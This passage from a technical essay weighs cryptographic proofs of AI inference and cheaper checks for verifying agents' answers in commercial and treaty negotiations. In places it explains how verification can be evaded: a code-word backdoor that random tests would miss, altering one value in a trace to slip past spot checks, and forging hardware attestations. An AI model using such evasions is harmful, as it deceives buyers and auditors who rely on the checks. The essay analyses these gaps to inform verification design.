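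These waits are long compared with the time an agent needs to write a message. NVIDIA reports that a server with eight of its Blackwell GPUs can generate more than 1,000 tokens per second for a single user with Llama 4 Maverick, FlashProve's test model. At that speed, a 100-token offer would take about a tenth of a second, and in 81 seconds the server could generate about 81,000 tokens.

The gap in throughput is much smaller. According to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Reports Blackwell Surpasses 1000 TPS/User Barrier with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick*, the same kind of server reaches 72,000 tokens per second when serving many users at once, or 9,000 per GPU. FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second per GPU in full batches, roughly 80 times fewer. The comparison is loose because the GPUs are from different generations and FlashProve's figure includes prompt tokens. But it suggests that a seller with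 many GPUs could prove many answers in bulk long before it could prove a single answer quickly.

Some of the wait should be easy to remove. Sable's verifier takes 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens, but its compiled core accounts for only 1.3 seconds. Most of the rest is overhead from the outer program, which is written in Python. Solberg estimates that a fully compiled verifier would need a few seconds. The seller can also shorten the wait by making a practice proof before the talks. Sable's first proof after the program starts takes 103 seconds instead of 92.5, because the program has to reserve memory and record its GPU instructions.

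Proving time is predictable. Sable takes 92.3 seconds to produce a proof for a passage from Wikipedia and 92.5 seconds for random tokens, because the prover does the same work regardless of the text's content. A seller can therefore promise a delivery time before it knows the question.

The agents can also keep negotiating while the prover works, because in Song's design it runs in the background once the model has finished its reply. Two agents could settle all their terms without waiting for proofs, then sign a contract that takes effect only if the proofs arrive and pass. The seller could then prove ten answers as one batch, which would take about two minutes, judging by FlashProve's times for one request and for 24. Sending the proofs would add 15 seconds, and checking them on ten threads another 21. The total wait would be about two minutes and 40 seconds instead of 13.5 minutes.

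Such a contract needs a rule for proofs that never arrive. Song wants providers to publish their deadlines and outages, and sets a target of at most one failure in about a million (2²⁰) responses for an honest provider. If a system met that target, a buyer could reasonably treat a missed deadline as a failed proof. No working system has yet shown a failure rate that low.

Canceling a contract doesn't undo everything that happened before the proofs arrived. If the buyer's agent relies on an unproven claim and reveals its budget in return, the seller still knows the budget after the contract is canceled. A buyer should wait for the proof before it gives away anything it can't take back.

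### How much time negotiations allow

For a deal that loses value steadily, the test above gives the longest wait worth accepting. If the computing cost is negligible, it is

*t* = −ln(1 − *p*)/*r*.

With a 10% risk of collapse, this is 10.5 minutes if the deal loses 1% of its value a minute and 10.5 hours if it loses 1% an hour. Other negotiations have fixed deadlines, and a proof that arrives late is worthless even if the deal was losing value slowly.

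| Negotiation | Time available | One proof, 81 s | Ten in sequence, 13.5 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online ad auction | About 0.1 s | No | No |
| Agents exchanging ten messages of 100 tokens without a pause | About 1 s | No | No |
| Deal losing 1% a minute | 10.5 minutes | Yes | No |
| Deal losing 1% an hour | 10.5 hours | Yes | Yes |
| EU public contract with negotiation | Normally at least 30 days for first offers | Yes | Yes |
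| Arms treaty (New START) | About 11 months | Yes | Yes |

The ad auction is the clearest case where a proof takes too long. When someone opens a web page, an exchange offers the advertising space to automated bidders and typically gives them about a tenth of a second to respond. Checking a FlashProve proof takes about 200 times as long, and making the proof takes additional time.

When AI agents shop for their users, a seller may have to respond as quickly as its competitors. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft, simulated such a market and found that buyers' agents strongly favored the first proposal they received, so a fast response had 10 to 30 times the advantage of a good one. A seller that waited 81 seconds for a proof would probably lose to a rival with a quick, unproven offer. Only the buyer or the market's operator can change this, for example by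 collecting offers for two minutes before choosing. Buyers who care about proofs would have a reason to accept that rule, since two minutes is short for most purchases.

Public procurement leaves far more time. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, a public body that uses the competitive procedure with negotiation must normally give bidders at least 30 days to submit their first offers. EU law also requires at least ten days between the award decision and the signing of most large contracts. A bidder could make more than 10,000 proofs in sequence during those ten days alone. Length is a bigger difficulty, because procurement documents are much longer than FlashProve's 1,024 tokens.

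Treaty talks take longer still. The United States and Russia opened formal talks on New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, in May 2009 and signed it in April 2010. An agreement about AI could need proofs of inference more directly. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), some of them at RAND, give the example of states that need to verify that powerful models are evaluated for risks to international security before being widely deployed. Even a four-hour proof, the estimate for Sable on a text of 131,072 tokens, would delay such talks very little.

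The uncertain cases lie between these extremes, in commercial deals that agents could settle in seconds but that companies now settle in days. In the supply contract, the companies probably lose almost nothing by waiting an extra two minutes, because the goods don't ship that afternoon. If the agents' software ends the session after 30 seconds of silence, the companies can change that setting.

### Preparing proofs before the talks

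The weight commitment fixes the model, so the seller can prove its answers to known prompts before the talks begin. During the talks, the buyer only has to download and check a proof, which takes about 22 seconds with FlashProve. If the buyer checks it the day before, the proof adds no delay. A bidder in an ad auction could use this method to show that its model had passed a test, even though it could never prove a bid in time.

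The seller can also prove answers in advance to questions it expects. Suppose the companies agree on a fixed question, such as "Do you accept this price for 2,000 units?", with a blank for the price. There are 2,001 whole-cent prices from 30 to 50 euros. Proving the model's answers for all of them would take one H100 about 5.2 hours and cost about $13. The seller would then store 38 GB of proofs and send only the one the buyer asks for.

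This works only for simple questions. A second blank for the quantity, with 100 possible values, would raise the cost to about $1,300 and the compute to more than 500 GPU-hours. A blank for the delivery date would multiply both again. No list can cover every clause a buyer might write.

Quick answers also make it easier for the buyer to find the seller's limit. A buyer that can ask about any price can halve the remaining range with each question, and 11 answers are enough to find the exact limit among 2,001 prices. Generating fresh proofs gives the seller some protection because 11 of them would take about 15 minutes. A seller with prepared proofs should agree in advance on how many questions the buyer may ask.

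Preparation also gives the seller a chance to cheat. If it knows the questions before it commits to the weights, it can train a model to answer them well and then commit to that model. The questions therefore have to be chosen after the commitment. One solution is to pick them from a large public collection, using a random number that a third party publishes after the seller commits. The seller can then make the proofs without the buyer's help, and the buyer can check that the random number determined the questions.

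The buyer's own questions need fresh proofs, because the seller can't prepare for a question that may quote an offer from a minute ago or a clause the buyer has just drafted. Song adds a random number from the client to every request so that a provider can't return a stored answer. This protects a client who pays for new computation, but it would also make prepared proofs useless. The buyer doesn't need the random number for an agreed yes-or-no question, because a committed model that always picks the highest-scoring token gives the same answer every time.

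A prover can do little of the work on a fresh proof before the conversation ends, because most of that work comes after it has committed to the whole trace. It could in principle commit to the first part of the conversation while the agents were still talking, since later tokens don't change the values that a transformer computes for earlier ones. But in Solberg's profile of a proof for 4,096 tokens, the commitment pass took 0.26 of about 1.57 seconds per layer, so finishing the entire pass early would save only about a sixth of the proving time.

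### The cost of a proved behavioral test

A buyer that wants to know how the seller's model generally behaves needs many answers. Suppose the test consists of 1,000 prompts of up to 1,024 tokens, each describing a situation and asking the model to answer yes or no to whether it would break an agreement. FlashProve would prove the answers in 42 batches, which would take about 2.6 hours on one H100 and cost about $6.50.

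With 42 H100s, all the batches could run at once and finish in about four minutes for the same rent. But the GPUs would also need host computers with about 1,000 CPU cores and 12 TB of memory in total, based on Help Net Security's figures for one prover. A seller that can wait until the next morning should use one GPU.

The four minutes cover only the proving. A thousand proofs total almost 19 GB, which takes 25 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. Checking them one at a time on a single thread takes 5.8 hours, but a computer with 24 threads and enough memory could check 24 at once and finish in about 15 minutes. The buyer can grade the answers itself, because each proven statement includes the yes-or-no answer.

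How much the buyer learns depends on how the questions were chosen. If a lottery draws 1,000 situations from a large collection and the model breaks none of the agreements, the buyer can be 95% confident that it would break one in fewer than 0.3% of the situations in the collection. In general, ruling out a violation rate of *v* at this confidence takes about 3/*v* answers with no violations. Lowering the bound to 0.03% would require 10,000 proofs, which would use about 26 GPU-hours, cost about $65 and fill 188 GB. The computing is affordable at this scale, but downloading and checking the proofs becomes a burden.

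The price also depends on limiting answers to yes or no. Checking a 24-token answer exactly in each situation would take 24 times as many proofs, which would use 62 GPU-hours and about 450 GB and cost about $155.

A dishonest seller could still pass by training its model to keep every agreement unless the prompt contains a particular code word, then using that word when it wants to break one. Random questions would almost never contain the word, so more proofs wouldn't help. The result is good evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary situations, but it does little to rule out a deception the seller planned before it published the commitment.

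### What bargaining theory assumes about verification

Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) studies agents that can promise to reveal private information if the other side makes a suitable promise in return. For example, a seller might reveal its lowest acceptable price only to a buyer whose program can't use it to push the price down to that limit. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that under certain conditions such agents can reach efficient agreements without a mediator.

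In their model, verified disclosure is free and immediate. The players' payoffs depend on their private information and actions, with no deduction for time or computing. In the proposed implementation, each agent's program can read the other's. Companies with secret weights can't allow that, so they would need proofs about particular facts instead, and the cost of those proofs could change the result.

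The cost of a proof affects which sellers use one. Suppose sellers' limits range evenly from 35 to 40 euros, and each extra euro in a seller's proven limit raises its price by a euro. If proofs are free, the seller with a limit of 40 proves it. The buyer then expects lower limits from the sellers who stay silent, so the seller with a limit of 39.90 also gains by proving its own. This continues down the range until the buyer can infer that a silent seller's limit is 35.

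Now let each proof cost *c* euros per unit. If every seller below some limit *f* stays silent, the buyer treats them all as average, with a limit of (35 + *f*)/2. The seller at *f* would gain (*f* − 35)/2 from a proof, so it is indifferent when that equals *c*. This gives

*f* = 35 + 2*c*.

For a contract of 2,000 units, a total cost of about one euro is less than a tenth of a cent per unit, so nearly every seller would prove its limit. If the delay cost one euro per unit, *f* would be 37, and 40% of the sellers would stay silent, leaving the buyer unable to tell those sellers apart. It is therefore reasonable to assume that verification is free in a slow deal, but not in one that loses value by the second.

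If both sides have something to prove, they can compute their proofs at the same time, so the wait doesn't double. But whoever sends a proof first gives away information and has to trust the other to send one back. A neutral service could hold both proofs, check them and release them together. This brings back a third party, but it learns only what the two sides were about to tell each other.

### Whether the agent will act on the answer

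A proof shows that an answer came from the committed weights, but the seller's company decides what to do with the answer. The company can let a different model make the offers, or run the committed model and have another program overrule it. A sales manager can also phone the buyer after the talks fail and accept 39 euros after all, in which case a buyer that treated the proof as the company's final word would have given up too early.

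The companies can make the model's answer legally binding by agreeing that an acceptance counts only with a proof that the committed model wrote it. They could ask an escrow service, which holds the payment, to check that proof before releasing the money. If the model rejects a price of 39 euros, nobody could close the deal at that price under the agreement. The check would add 81 seconds to the signing.

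This works only as long as both companies want to keep the rule. Suppose the goods cost the seller 37 euros to make and the model rejects an offer of 39. Both companies would gain from a sale at 39, so they have a reason to cancel the rule and sign an ordinary contract. The buyer can foresee this, which weakens the refusal from the start. For the refusal to be credible, the seller would have to lose something by bypassing the model, such as a deposit or its reputation with other buyers.

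The problem is smaller for promises about later conduct, because the seller can keep proving what its model decides. Suppose the contract lets the seller's agent make 1,000 decisions a day, such as which customer receives scarce stock first. If each decision needs at most 1,024 tokens of input and a one-token answer, proving a day's decisions costs about $6.50, the same as the behavioral test. The buyer would still need delivery records to see whether the warehouse followed those decisions.

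States would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. In Baker and colleagues' example, a government could prove that a public service's answers come from a model that inspectors have evaluated. But no number of such proofs can show that the government isn't running a different model elsewhere.

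## Cheaper checks when a full proof is too slow

An online ad auction allows about a tenth of a second for a bid, while a FlashProve proof takes about 81 seconds to make, send and check. Faster checks exist, but each lacks something that a full proof provides, usually the secrecy of the weights or the near-certainty of catching a false claim.

### Proving only the answers that a lottery selects

A seller can send an answer immediately and prove it later only if a random draw selects it. With each answer, the seller's agent sends a signed hash of the prompt, the answer, the weight commitment and any random seed. The two sides then draw a random number, for example by each committing to a number in advance and adding the two. If the draw selects the answer, the seller must deliver a proof within an agreed time or lose a deposit. Computing the hash takes far less than a millisecond, so this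 is fast enough even for an ad auction.

Because the seller commits before the draw, it can't run one model for customers and a better-behaved one for auditors, a practice Anchuri and colleagues call "fairwashing".

Suppose a lie earns the seller *G* if nobody audits it and costs the seller *F* if somebody does. With an audit probability of *p*, the expected gain from lying is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*. Lying therefore doesn't pay if

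*p* > *G*/(*F* + *G*).

For a gain of $1,000 and a penalty of $50,000, the threshold is just under 2%. At that rate, FlashProve's overhead falls from 72 to 94 times inference to an average of 1.4 to 1.8 times. But those figures assume full batches, and a provider that proves 2% of its answers has to give about 1,200 answers to fill a batch of 24. If it proves each selected answer alone, at an overhead of about 460 times, the average is about nine times inference.

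*G* has to be the most a single lie could earn. At an audit rate of 2%, a provider that lies in every answer has a 95% chance of being caught within 150 answers, but one that lies only in its most valuable answer escapes 98% of the time. In the supply contract, a false refusal might raise the price by 3 euros on 2,000 units, a gain of 6,000 euros. With a deposit of 50,000 euros, the audit probability would have to be about 11%. A seller with only one such answer might as well prove it after the talks, since the proof costs about four cents. Lotteries are more useful to a company that gives thousands of answers a day.

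The penalty also costs honest sellers money when their prover fails. If the prover crashes on 1% of the answers it has to prove, a 2% audit rate and a $50,000 penalty cost an honest seller an average of $10 per answer. At Song's target of about one failure in a million, the average cost is a tenth of a cent per answer.

Some evidence suggests that providers need this kind of deterrent. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on identifying models from their outputs alone, cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the official weights. Some of those providers may have compressed the model to save money, with no intent to deceive, but their customers still didn't get the model they asked for.

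### Opening random paths through the trace

Anchuri and colleagues' protocol replaces the full proof with a spot check. The prover runs the model, commits to every intermediate value with a tree of hashes, and sends the short commitment with the answer. The verifier then picks one number in the output at random. The prover reveals that number, the numbers that fed into it and the weights that connect them. If the inputs were 2 and 3 and the weights 4 and 1, for example, their weighted sum must be 11 before any further function is applied. The verifier then picks one of those inputs at random and checks it the same way, continuing backward until it reaches the prompt.

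Checking unconnected numbers would be less effective than checking a connected path. In Anchuri and colleagues' experiments, two similar models differed mainly in their later layers, so a check in an early layer would often find nothing wrong. A path always passes through the later layers and ends at the prompt, which the prover can't change.

For Llama-2-7B on a desktop computer, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388 seconds to generate a proof. The spot check's proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB, but takes only about 0.3 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second.

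The protocol is designed to catch a provider that runs a different model. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights differ only slightly, and found measurable differences in every block of layers. They also tried to forge traces by repeatedly adjusting the numbers to fit the real model's weights. None of about 3.5 million paths through the forged traces came close to passing.

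A seller who wants to change one word has an easier task. Suppose its model scores "yes" slightly higher than "no", and the seller wants "no". It can run the real model, change a single number in the trace just before the output, and compute everything after that point correctly. Only a path through the changed number will expose it. Anchuri and colleagues show that one path has at most a 1/*N* chance of catching such a change, where *N* is the width of the widest layer. If the altered layer has 4,096 numbers, as many of Llama-2-7B's do, the buyer would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching the change. At 3.4 MB each, those paths would take up about 42 GB.

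The extra paths would also reveal much of the model. The size of the proof implies that each path reveals roughly 800,000 of the model's 7 billion weights. About 6,000 random paths would reveal half of them, and 12,000 would reveal about three quarters. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving in zero knowledge that the revealed values are consistent, instead of showing them, which should still take much less work than proving the whole computation, but they haven't built this.

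The verifier also has to choose the path. If the prover derived it from a hash, the prover could retry in private until the path missed the change. A buyer therefore can't pass the result on to an arbitrator.

Anchuri and colleagues describe another protocol, in which two servers run the same model and at least one of them is honest. If their answers differ, the client finds the first step where their traces differ, halving the range with each question, and checks only that step. This takes about 20 questions for a trace of a million steps. A seller with a secret model would have to give its weights to the company that runs the second server.

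### Checking the server's matrix products

If the weights are public, the client can check the largest part of the computation as the server does it. Merbaum and colleagues developed a protocol for this called Maverick (unrelated to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick). The server runs the model and sends the client the result of every matrix product. The client performs the steps that take less computation, such as softmax and normalization, and uses the results as inputs to the next products. It then checks that the server multiplied correctly.

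The usual random test for matrix products doesn't reduce the work here, because a model generating an answer multiplies each matrix by only one list of numbers per token, and combining all the matrix's rows takes as much work as that multiplication. Merbaum and colleagues' client combines only a few rows. That alone would usually miss an error in a single entry of the product, so the protocol first applies an error-correcting code to the matrix, which spreads any error over many entries. Anyone can prepare the encoded matrices in advance because the weights are public. The client keeps its choice of rows secret so that the server can't confine errors to entries the client doesn't check.

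The server does no computation beyond the inference. A laptop checks a token of Qwen3-32B in 8.5 milliseconds. It receives and checks 7 to 15 tokens per second from Llama 4, which is too large to run on the laptop. The conversion to integers also loses less accuracy than Sable's. It changes the perplexity of Qwen3-32B by only 0.04% relative to an 8-bit version, because the client returns to floating point after every product.

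The main drawback is the amount of data transferred. For Qwen3-32B, the server sends about 13.8 MB per token, and a laptop needs the results for the prompt as well as the answer. For a 1,024-token prompt, that is about 14 GB, which takes nearly two minutes to transfer on the one-gigabit connection used in the tests and 19 minutes at 100 megabits per second. On the slower connection, a client would get a Sable proof covering four times as many tokens from the same model much sooner than it would get this data. A desktop with a suitable graphics card avoids most of the delay by processing the prompt itself.

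A seller with a secret model can't use this protocol, even if someone else prepares the encoded matrices. The client sees the input and output of every matrix multiplication, and each pair gives the client equations for the weights. For a matrix with 5,120 columns, 5,120 linearly independent inputs are enough to solve for every weight, so one long conversation could reveal the whole matrix.

### Hiding test tokens in the prompt

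*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) starts from methods that hide a customer's prompt from the companies processing it. In secure multi-party computation, the customer splits each number that encodes the prompt into random-looking shares, such as 12 for one server and −7 for another to represent 5. The servers can run a whole model on these shares by exchanging messages, without either learning the prompt.

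The customer adds three test tokens at random positions in the prompt and prevents them from affecting the real ones. A trusted party has already computed the scores that the correct model gives after these tokens. The servers can't tell which tokens are tests, so they have to run the correct model on every token or guess which ones are tests. For a 128-token prompt, the chance of guessing all three positions is about one in 366,000.

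The test can detect very small changes to a model. Pal and colleagues added up the differences between the expected and returned scores. For an unchanged model, rounding produced a total of at most 10.9, while a single step of extra training produced at least 471. They tested only models of up to 8 billion weights.

The servers could still cheat by skipping one token at random, which the test tokens would miss about 98% of the time. To catch this, Pal and colleagues mix one of 100 random signals into the real tokens, and a small program tries to identify the signal from the results. A server that skips a token has at most a 1% chance of passing. But the program identifies the signal only about 99% of the time. If its errors at different tokens were independent and every token had to match, an honest server would fail on 72% of 128-token prompts.

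On an A100 with Llama-2-7B, the method took 22.1 seconds to produce one token, compared with 369.7 seconds for zkLLM. Pal and colleagues describe it as about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method. The ratio was similar for a 100-token reply (2,260 seconds against 35,860), but only because they ran a new zkLLM proof for each token. A single zkLLM proof can cover a whole finished reply, and it took 620 seconds for 2,048 tokens on the same model and GPU. One full proof is therefore probably faster than this method for replies of more than a few dozen tokens.

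The method assumes public weights, so it doesn't help a seller who wants to hide a model from the buyer. It also assumes that a trusted party prepares the tests and that the servers don't all collude. If they pooled their shares, they could read the prompt and find the test tokens. The check adds very little overhead for a customer who already uses multi-party computation to keep prompts private.

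### Letting an auditor rerun the model

A seller may be willing to show its weights to an auditor, such as the evaluator who tested the model, but not to the buyer. The auditor can then check the output by repeating the computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a short fingerprint that makes this check possible even when the two computers round differently.

The server takes the 128 largest numbers in the model's last hidden layer, once for the prompt and then once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because they change less than small ones when additions happen in a different order. The server finds a polynomial that passes through these numbers at their positions and sends its coefficients, which take 258 bytes. The auditor runs the model over the finished text in one pass and compares the results. Each number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and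 the check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ.

In tests on several GPUs and software versions, honest runs had at most 28 mismatches. Changing the hidden instructions produced at least 67, and using a different model at least 125. For Llama-2-13B, the fingerprint adds 0.26 milliseconds per token on the server, and checking it takes 81 milliseconds.

Ong and colleagues also compare these times with zkLLM's, but they misread the earlier results. They take 986 seconds as the time to make a proof and 803 seconds as the time to check it, and conclude that a 2,000-token reply would take 23 days to prove. zkLLM needs the 986 seconds only once, for the weight commitment, and the 803 seconds to prove a whole text of 2,048 tokens. TOPLOC is still thousands of times faster, but this comparison won't give a buyer a good estimate of how long a proof takes.

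Like FlashProve's looser policy, TOPLOC doesn't check which model wrote the text, so a server can generate the reply with a cheaper model, run the correct model over it once, and send a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues also warn that slight changes to the prompt or a little extra training are much harder to detect.

*DiFR* (2025) checks which model wrote the text by having the server and the auditor share the random seed. The auditor can then predict nearly every token the correct model would choose, and the server has to send only the reply. Where rounding could change a close choice between tokens, the auditor should use Cankaya's bit-exact rerun instead.

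*DiFR* points out that a systematic fault will show up across randomly chosen replies, so an auditor can gain high confidence in a provider's whole service by checking only a sample. But to verify a single important refusal, the auditor has to check that specific reply.

### Relying on attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The seller can load a program that hashes the weights, checks them against the published commitment, and signs each of the model's answers. The buyer can check the signatures in milliseconds, but also needs the source code to see what the program does, because the attestation only identifies which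 program is running.

Running a model in a GPU's protected mode doesn't reduce its accuracy, because the original floating-point model is used. It also allows long contracts, hidden instructions, private reasoning and random sampling, a combination that no current proof system supports for a large model. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100, Zhu and colleagues at Phala Network, which offers confidential computing, found that the protected mode slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%. For large models and long texts, the slowdown was close to zero.

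Companies already use such hardware. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Google's Private AI Compute gives its servers credentials only after they pass attestation. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have outlined a similar scheme, in which a separate server releases decryption keys only to a machine that has started the expected software.

Hardware attestation is vulnerable to someone with physical access to the machine. noze notes that Nvidia does not claim the H100's protected mode stops "sophisticated physical attacks". In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, and showed that an attacker could then pass off work on an unprotected Nvidia GPU as protected.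 The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, and a seller that runs the negotiation on its own servers has both.

The case for hardware is strongest when a neutral data center houses the machine and both sides already rely on the same chip maker. The buyer then gets an answer from the real model at nearly full speed, and the seller keeps its weights secret. For most commercial messages, waiting for a proof is a bigger problem than the risk that someone will open the server and extract a key.

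A cryptographic proof is better than hardware attestation when one of the parties controls the machine, or when the parties don't trust the same manufacturer, as could easily happen between rival states. Someone who steals an attestation key can sign any number of false answers, and the signatures will look genuine. To forge a proof, an attacker would have to break the underlying cryptography or find a flaw in the verifier. The buyer can have its own experts look for such flaws, but it has no comparable way to inspect a chip in the seller's building.

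The seller can also combine the two by having its agent negotiate on attested hardware and later prove a random sample of its answers, along with any refusal that decides the price. A seller with a stolen key would still risk losing its deposit. The hardware has to run the same integer model as the prover, so the seller would give up some accuracy.

The table shows which method suits the time available, whether the weights are secret, and how much the parties trust each other. The times assume a 100-megabit connection.

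| Time available | Weights | Trust between the parties | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Secret | The buyer can collect a large penalty | Signed answer, proved later if a lottery selects it |
| Under a second | Secret | Both trust the chip maker and whoever houses the machine | Attested hardware |
| About a second | The buyer may see some of them | The buyer fears only a swap of the whole model | Random paths through the trace |
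| About a second | An auditor may see them | Both trust the auditor | Activation fingerprint or exact rerun |
| About a second per token, including the prompt | Public | None needed | Checking the server's matrix products |
| About 20 seconds per token | Public | The servers don't all collude, and a trusted party prepares the tests | Hidden test tokens |
| A minute and a half or more | Secret | None needed | FlashProve, for a short prompt and a one-token answer |
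| Two minutes or more | Public | None needed | Sable, for a full reply |
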